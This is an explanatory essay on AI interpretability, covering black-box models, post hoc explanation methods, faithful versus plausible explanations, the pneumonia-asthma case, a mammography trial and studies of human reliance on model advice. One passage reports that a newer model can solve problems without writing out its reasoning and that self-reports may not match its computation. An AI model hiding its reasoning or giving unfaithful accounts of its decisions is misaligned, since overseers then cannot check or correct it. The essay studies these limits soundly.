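# Why AI systems should be interpretable, and how explaining a model differs from explaining a human decision

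## What does it mean to explain a model's decision?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces its outputs, and also the name for research that aims at this understanding. Models now help decide who gets a loan, which patients count as high-risk and which defendants get bail, but nobody fully understands how the most capable models work. People affected by these decisions want reasons, often so that they can dispute them. Engineers want explanations to find faults, professionals want to know when to rely on a model, and regulators want to check that it serves aims society accepts.

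People often object that requiring AI systems to be explainable is too demanding, because people cannot fully explain their own decisions and patients still trust experienced clinicians. The strength of this objection depends largely on what counts as an explanation and what would make one true.

### Why a neural network is a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, but Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if its owner published it.

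Publishing a neural network would not do much to explain its decisions. The network is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts little by little until the outputs are good. Developers design the procedure but not the abilities it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those abilities. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes its interpretability research, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

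A model's makers can inspect all of its workings and still not know why it made a decision. They can print every parameter and record the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input, but the numbers come with no explanation of what they represent. Someone who did one multiplication a second would need more than three hundred years to compute a single word from a model with ten billion parameters, and would have checked the arithmetic without learning why the model produced that word.

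The network's obvious parts don't correspond to distinct ideas either. Sharkey and colleagues report that early researchers looked for the job of each artificial neuron and found that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

### Where explanations come from

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Rudin gives an example with three rules, which an algorithm found in data from Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. For a man of 19, the first rule applies, and that is the entire reason for the prediction.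 Rudin wants models like this to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions, and the case for doing so depends largely on how much accuracy they give up.

When a model is already a black box, people usually explain its outputs post hoc, using a separate method after the model has produced them. LIME, for instance, removes words from a text or blanks out patches of an image, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, without using the model's internal workings. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reproduces a case in which LIME picks out the words that led a model to classify a paragraph as being about atheism rather than Christianity.

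Studies of activations examine the computation inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model supplied "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers trained a more readable stand-in for part of the network, made of units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and found that units for Texas were active on the way to the answer. When they replaced the pattern for Texas in the original model with the pattern for California, taken from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the model did use Texas as an intermediate step, although it also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

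This is persuasive because the test does not depend on the explanation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that the intervention would have exposed a wrong account. But the method is laborious and its coverage is patchy. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

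The easiest explanation to get is the model's own. People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model that screens loan applications might write that the income looks adequate but two missed payments suggest a risk, and then recommend refusal. This is a self-report, meaning what a person or a model says about the causes of its own decision. Experiments are needed to test whether a self-report matches the computation. Either way, a self-report can leave a lot out. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

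### One refused loan

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants as 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and two missed payments scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, so the lender refuses the loan.

Because the formula is an inherently interpretable model, that line of arithmetic explains the refusal completely. Lundberg and Lee (2017) say in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The formula also explains every other decision the lender will make. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this global interpretability, as opposed to a local explanation of one output, which is all most applicants want.

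One local answer is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. It needs something to compare with. Let the average applicant have an income of 50,000 and no missed payments, and so a score of 10. The refused applicant is 8 points short of that, and the attribution divides up the 8 points. For a weighted sum, Lundberg and Lee multiply each weight by the input's distance from the average:

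- Income: 2 × (4 − 5) = −2
- Missed payments: −3 × (2 − 0) = −6

The shares add up to the whole gap, as the method requires. They also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If that person had the same income and one missed payment, the applicant would get 0 for income and −3 for missed payments, even though the model and the application hadn't changed.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year and would have got it on £45,000. In the present case, either one fewer missed payment or an income of 55,000 would have brought the score to exactly 5. Which is more useful to know depends on the applicant, who cannot undo a missed payment but might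 earn more in future. This is why Wachter and colleagues suggest that giving several counterfactuals will often be better than giving only the one with the smallest change.

### Why a large network is harder

The loan example is easy because each input affects the score independently. Suppose a second lender starts everyone at 10 points and takes off 8 only if the applicant both earns less than average and has missed a payment. The same applicant scores 2 again. If we start from the average applicant and lower the income first, the score stays at 10 until we add the missed payments, which remove all 8 points. If we add the missed payments first, lowering the income removes all 8. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, averages over every possible order and here assigns −4 to each input. This split is fair, but an applicant who reads that their income lowered their score by 4 points will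 be misled, since bringing either input back to average would restore all 8.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, make the same criticism using animals as an example. If someone calls a creature a spider only when it has eight legs and no wings, their judgment depends on legs and wings together, so a single weight for legs can't express it.

A language model has interactions like this throughout, and far more than two inputs. Exact attribution compares the outputs for every subset of the inputs. Two inputs have four subsets, thirty have more than a billion, and a prompt can run to thousands of words. In practice, attribution methods sample the subsets or assume that the inputs vary independently. The rule of weight times distance also depends on that assumption, which surely does not hold for real incomes and missed payments. *Explaining individual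 predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the rule for linear models with independent inputs and derives a different calculation for dependent inputs.

Other parts of the loan example have no clear equivalent for a prompt. One is the average applicant, because the idea of an average sentence makes no sense. Another is the smallest change to an application, which is easy to find when there are only two numbers to change. A prompt can be reworded in countless ways, and Wachter and colleagues leave open how to measure which alternative is closest to the original, even in simpler cases.

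A complex model can still be approximated by a simple one that imitates it near a particular case. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these approximations to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well within its range and fails outside it. An approximation can be very useful to an expert who knows its range, but a layperson who takes it for a description of the whole model is likely to be misled.

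### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the first lender's letter gives a short employment history as the reason for the refusal. The applicant has changed jobs twice and finds this believable, but the formula never uses employment history.

The letter is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often conflate the two, which they think is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning, that may be worse than any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness.

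Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. When volunteers rate explanations, their ratings therefore measure plausibility. Better performance on a task does not show that an explanation is faithful either. A system could highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing true from the highlights about how the model works.

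An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in such data, so a model that uses race can match the scores of one that doesn't. This objection concerns what COMPAS computes and doesn't settle whether its scores harm Black defendants more than others.

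Looking inside the network does not remove the problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn an activation into English text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. The text scores higher the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Šekrst and Geld reply that this score shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. "The woman drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest at a party even if her glass holds cider. Anthropic warns that the texts sometimes contain invented details, and its researchers look for independent support before they fully trust a finding.

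Better tests interfere with the model, as swapping Texas for California did. A simpler test deletes the inputs that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same tests to inherently interpretable models, because they think the claim that a model is interpretable needs proof. They also expect that no explanation will be faithful in every case, since every simplification loses something, so they propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and set of inputs. That seems right, and it means that a claim of faithfulness is incomplete unless it specifies the model and inputs it covers.

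### Cause and justification

A faithful explanation gives the cause of a decision but does not show that the decision was good. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. If they would stop trusting the person after learning that the birthday is in June, then the star sign does explain their trust, even though it is not a good reason for it.

In the loan example, likewise, two missed payments at three points each caused the refusal. To justify it, the lender would have to show that missed payments predict default, that three points is a sensible weight for them, and that the law allows their use. The formula contains none of this, and neither would the most detailed record of activations. A reviewer may also find good grounds for refusing an applicant whom the model turned down for a bad reason. People confuse the cause of a decision with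 its justification because they offer explanations for several purposes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists some of them, including learning, checking what the explainer has understood, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading.

Broniatowski similarly distinguishes an explanation, which describes the mechanism behind an output, from an interpretation, which is an account of what the output means for the user's purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. Rudin instead uses "interpretable" for models that people can follow by design and "explainable" for black boxes with a post hoc account attached. Jacovi and Goldberg use the two terms interchangeably. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three competing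 positions on how they relate and no consensus. Below, "interpretability" keeps its broad sense of how far people can understand the way a model produces its outputs, and an "explanation" is any account of why a model produced an output, whatever its source and whether or not it is faithful.

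## When is accuracy enough without an explanation?

Machines that sort letters by postcode do so without explaining their decisions. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give two conditions under which a system can do without explanations. Either its mistakes have no serious consequences, or people have studied the problem so well, and tested the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it even though it isn't perfect. A program that chooses advertisements meets the first condition, but an aircraft's collision avoidance system has to meet the second.

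### What a test score leaves out

Where neither condition holds, Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations because the problem is incompletely specified. Developers train a model to meet a goal they can measure, but people also want things that nobody has worked out how to measure. A lender may want fair decisions without being able to list every way a decision could be unfair. A carmaker can't list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. Developers may train a clinical system to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. An explanation is one way to see how a model handles what its developers left out.

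Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers may be unsure where a missile is, but they can calculate how unsure they are and allow for it. More data often reduces this kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't help with an underspecified problem, as Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) said in their conference tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. A million more loan records would improve a model's predictions of defaults but wouldn't help its developers define fairness.

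Zachary Lipton reasons in much the same way in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Calculating an accuracy score takes only the model's predictions and the right answers, so people who have the score and still want an explanation must want something else. Lipton finds five such things in the research literature:

- Trust, which can mean confidence that the model performs well, a feeling of ease with it, or willingness to hand over control.
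- Causality, meaning clues about what causes what, which scientists can then test.
- Transferability, or good performance in conditions unlike those of the training data.
- Informativeness, such as similar past cases that help a doctor judge a suggested diagnosis.
- Fair and ethical decisions, which the law sometimes backs with a right to an explanation.

Trusting a model doesn't always require an explanation. Lipton points out that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability adds nothing. People may also care which cases a model gets wrong, since they lose little by handing decisions over to a model that fails only where they would fail too. They can check this by comparing the model's errors with their own. Explanations can also do harm when they help people game a system. For example, borrowers who know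 how credit scoring works can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same as before.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project on cost-effective healthcare looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods using the records of 14,199 adult pneumonia inpatients at 78 hospitals. About 11% had died. The records included 46 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on a random 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Patients with a very low predicted risk of death could then be considered for home treatment.

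One of the methods produced rules that doctors could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the method also learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

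The rule reflected a real pattern, though it looked absurd because doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to hospital faster. A model that had learned the pattern might have advised doctors to send these patients home, without the intensive care that was keeping them alive.

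Accuracy on past data could not reveal the danger. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care, and that 25% would die at home. Every asthma patient in the data was in hospital, including those in the test set, so the death rate in the test set is also 5%. A model that predicts 5% therefore looks accurate, while one that predicts 25% looks badly wrong, even though 25% is the risk a doctor needs to know before sending someone home. A bigger test set would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

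The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the team was sure the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. The team could have corrected this, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but it decided against using the networks on patients because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, and the networks rated them as low-risk for the same bad reason. The team preferred models such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient as the lender's formula does for an applicant. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing the weight for asthma.

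Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of interpretable model on the 14,199 patients. It uses a separate curve for each fact about a patient, adds a few terms for pairs of facts, and sums the results, so a doctor can inspect the curve for age or asthma and redraw it if necessary. The model showed the asthma pattern again. It also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The researchers on the original project had not noticed either of these two patterns.

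The case shows that a high test score can hide a dangerous model, but it is weaker evidence that only an explanation could have prevented the harm. Ambrosino et al. and Cooper et al. both stated their assumption that patients at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. Anyone who knew that the data covered only inpatients could question this without looking at a model. The readable rule identified a group of patients for whom the assumption was false, but it still took doctors who knew about asthma to recognise the problem.

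The pattern is still useful for some purposes. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would do better to keep it.

### The case for accuracy alone

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the case for accuracy without explanation in 2020 with a cancer patient's choice between two surgeons. The AI surgeon cures 90% of its patients but can't explain how it works, and the human surgeon cures 80%. Hinton asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. A ban would mean ten fewer cures for every hundred patients, and it is hard to think of an explanation worth that much to them. In a University of Toronto article, Hinton also argues that people read written numbers without being able to explain how.

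The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before they understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Clinicians' judgments also often rest on experience they can't fully put into words.

London adds that plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. If doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why, and are often wrong about why, then demanding an explanation first can lead to deaths. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote London's conclusion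 that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that a more accurate system may not benefit patients more, because doctors may ignore a system they don't understand or misinterpret its output. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore leave patients better off, and a trial in hospitals can show whether it does. Patients may not share the preference for interpretability, however. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other areas.

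Hinton's surgeon has a record of what happened to the patients it treated, which the pneumonia models lacked. The neural networks' accuracy measured how well they predicted deaths among patients whom doctors had treated without the networks' advice. Nobody knew what would happen once doctors acted on the predictions. London's argument also relies on results from treatment, since doctors gave patients aspirin and lithium and saw that they worked. It is a good argument for trusting an unexplained model that has done well in a trial, but a poor one for trusting a model because of its score on old records. London himself insists on careful testing.

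### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening now has a large trial of this kind. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported mammogram reading. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and helped them spot cancers by showing a risk score from 1 to 10 and, for the higher scores, marks on suspicious areas. The marks showed radiologists where to look, but not why the system had marked an area.

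The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher (a ratio of 1.20). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met this standard. The trial makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely but doesn't establish that AI reduces them.

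The evidence on detection was more clearly favourable. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups. The improvement was consistent across ages and breast densities.

A health service deciding whether to adopt the system would have gained little from an explanation. The trial compared two complete ways of working, so its results already include any mistakes radiologists made by trusting the AI too much or too little. A hidden flaw like the asthma pattern would have shown up as extra interval cancers if it affected enough women. An explanation might have been more useful to a radiologist who disagreed with a mark, or to researchers who wanted to know why detection improved for invasive cancers but not for those that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

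A trial covers only the population and conditions it tested. Sweden invites women for screening every 18 months to two years, or every year if their risk is higher, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Results from a Swedish trial might not carry over to a country that screens less often or has only one radiologist read each mammogram. Conditions also change after a trial, as hospitals replace their scanners and manufacturers update their software. Using a model can also change the facts it depends on, as Lipton observes about the pneumonia case. If hospitals had treated asthma patients less aggressively because a model rated them as low-risk, those patients would no longer have been low-risk.

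This is a fair objection, but it also applies to drugs, which doctors often prescribe to people unlike those in the trials. The usual remedy is to keep checking results and to run new trials when conditions change a lot. An explanation could help developers decide which changes matter. If they knew that a system relied on a quirk of one manufacturer's scanner, they would not expect it to work on another's. But a faithful explanation of a large neural network is hard to get, whereas a hospital can count missed cancers without understanding the network.

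The case for requiring an explanation is stronger before a trial begins. Cooper and colleagues thought it would be unethical to assign pneumonia patients at random to hospital or home, because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested giving a random selection of clinicians access to a model and comparing how patients fared with and without it. Such a trial might have found the model safe on average even if it harmed asthma patients, who would have been a small part of the total. Someone would have had to think of checking asthma patients separately to discover the harm, and by then some might have died. Because the doctors could read the rule, they worked out what was wrong at the next project meeting.

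### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

The doctors could do this because the rule was readable. Rudin thinks readable models should replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions, and that adding post hoc explanations to black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate.

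Many researchers assume that interpretable models predict less well. Hatherley and colleagues quote DARPA, the American defence research agency, which asserted in 2016 that there is an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Caruana and colleagues report results that don't fit this assumption. They measure the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They also used this measure on a much larger set of records, where the task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The black boxes here are the random forest and the boosted trees, which combine many decision trees.

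| Model | Interpretable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Sum of curves | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Sum of curves, with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The best interpretable model was the most accurate on pneumonia and matched the best black box on hospital readmission. According to Caruana, it was also as accurate as the best of the 1990s neural networks on the pneumonia data. Those networks may not have had much of an advantage, though. Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of their eight models were all within one percentage point of each other. They calculated that it would take between about 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to show that any of the others really differed from logistic regression. On another of the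 project's datasets, however, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, which is a serious loss if logistic regression is the only alternative.

The interpretability of the winning models is also debatable. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues explain a prediction by showing the few that matter most for that patient. Lipton doubts that weighted sums and lists of rules are interpretable at every size, since a long enough one can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

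In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says it is "just not true" that black boxes must be more accurate for loan decisions, criminal risk predictions and many problems in healthcare, because the data are too noisy to support so much complexity. A borrower may default because of an illness or a lost job two years later, which no application form can record. Once a model has captured the main patterns, extra complexity mostly fits accidents of the training data. Rudin and collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models will perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

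Rudin also relies on the fact that many quite different models often fit the same data equally well. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. A large set often contains a simple model, and perhaps one that also meets a fairness requirement. If it does, a lender that used a black box instead would give up interpretability without gaining accuracy.

Interpretability may even improve accuracy. Rudin used machine learning to help maintain New York's power grid, working from messy records that went back to the 1880s. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the power company's engineers could see what was going wrong and helped correct both the models and the data. Accuracy rose well above the black box's. This is one project, described by the person who ran it, but the mechanism is plausible and resembles what happened with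 the asthma rule.

None of this shows that an interpretable model will always be as good as a black box, and Boris Babic, a critic of explainable AI, told the medical magazine Proto (2021) that interpretable models may equal or exceed black boxes in some situations but not in all. Rudin's argument is strongest when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful facts and the outcome depends partly on chance, as with loans and bail. Hinton's gap of ten percentage points may not exist in those cases, and a developer who wants to use a black box should have to show that it does.

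Interpretable models are harder to build for mammograms, because an image contains millions of pixels that mean nothing individually, and a short list of rules about them would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin thinks that interpretable models can still work for images, for example by comparing parts of a new image with past cases. But *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey from the University of Maine and Duke University, where Rudin works, lists neural networks that use this method among ten technical challenges for the field. A health service that wanted an interpretable model for breast screening would need evidence that the model finds as many cancers as the system in the Swedish trial.

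## Do explanations help people know when to trust a model?

When an AI system marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist has to decide whether to believe it. Trial results show how accurate the system's marks are on average, but not which ones are wrong. Many researchers hope that explanations will help people recognize the wrong ones. Most experiments have found little or no benefit, though a 2026 study of law-school test questions found a large one.

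### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. They reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts everything an accurate model recommends is not relying on it appropriately, because they also accept its mistakes.

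People can trust a good model for the wrong reasons. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) say that people trust a model if they believe it will meet a contract and accept the risk that it won't. The contract can be any expectation, for example that a credit score will predict defaults or that it won't discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy if it can meet the contract, and trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by secretly making the model worse and checking whether people trust it less.

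Suppose a company builds an accurate model and gives it an attractive interface. Users who trust the model because of the interface would also trust a bad model with the same interface, so their trust is unwarranted even though this model is accurate. Distrust can be unwarranted too, and *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that researchers should try to prevent both. An explanation therefore succeeds when it makes people distrust a bad model.

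Warranted trust can come from a model's record or from its reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses, or one who cites respectable studies. Explanations can only help with trust based on reasoning, and only if users understand how the model really reached its output and recognise that the method is good. A layperson who knows nothing about diagnosing pneumonia might follow every step of a short decision tree and still not know whether the tree was any good.

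In principle, an explanation can improve decisions without improving the model. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some groups of applicants than others. A loan officer who learned from an explanation which groups those were would know when to take the model's advice.

### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

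Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Its user follows 90% of the right advice and overrides 40% of the wrong advice, and so acts correctly in 80% of cases:

- Right advice followed: 80% × 90% = 72%
- Wrong advice overridden: 20% × 40% = 8%

Now suppose that an explanation makes the advice more convincing. The user follows 95% of the right advice but overrides only 25% of the wrong advice:

- Right advice followed: 80% × 95% = 76%
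- Wrong advice overridden: 20% × 25% = 5%

The total rises to 81%, so researchers who measured only the total would count the explanation as a success. But the user now catches a quarter of the model's errors instead of two fifths, which is a serious loss if the user's job is to catch them.

The total rises only because the model is usually right. The explanation raises the share of right advice that the user follows by 5 percentage points, but lowers the share of wrong advice that the user overrides by 15. It therefore raises the total only if right advice is more than three times as common as wrong advice, so the model must be right more than 75% of the time. If the model were right 60% of the time, the same explanation would lower the total from 70% to 67%.

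An experiment that includes no wrong advice can't detect the harm done when explanations persuade people to follow wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, a limitation noted in the paper. When all the advice is correct, any explanation that persuades people to follow it will seem helpful.

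### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the lender's formula, that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers varied whether participants could see the weights and whether the model used two facts about each apartment or eight. With one exception, everyone saw the same prediction for the same apartment, so differences in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

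In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, which suggests they understood it. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-fact black box, but they didn't follow it more closely. Doing so would have been wise, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

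The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers had invented it so that the model's price would be far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than those who saw a black box. The same thing happened in the second experiment, where the researchers divided all the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people.

In the third experiment, when people estimated every price before they saw the model, the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, the weights did harm again, but the harm essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the weights did harm by distracting people from the apartment itself.

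The weights explained the model completely and faithfully, so unfaithfulness can't have caused the problem. The apartment experiments are a good reason to treat an explanation's usefulness as separate from its faithfulness and plausibility, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) does. The experiments tested only laypeople and one kind of model, though, and the harm depended on how unusual the apartment was. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, showing people the weights made no significant difference to how closely they followed the model.

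### When people and the model are equally good

Several earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when a model explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in these studies were more accurate alone than when people used their advice. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. When a model is that much more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy.

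Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American exam in logical reasoning. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words, which LIME picked out in most versions. For the LSAT questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for the model's answer, whether or not the answer was right.

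On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

These totals combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The LSAT arguments were plausible but not faithful, because they contained no information about how the model had reached its answer. They still seem to have persuaded people.

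Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on these reviews were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less. They also tried presenting the case for a second answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with doubtful advice less often, but this didn't significantly improve their accuracy, which also depends on whether they can find a better answer.

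### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might be better than laypeople at spotting a bad explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73.0% of the time on two cases without AI. They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians were also shown heatmaps as explanations, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

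The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps should have shown clinicians that the models were biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that was trained to predict age and rated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

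With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps may have helped moderately or not at all. Even a 7.2-point benefit would have left about a third of the harm caused by the biased models.

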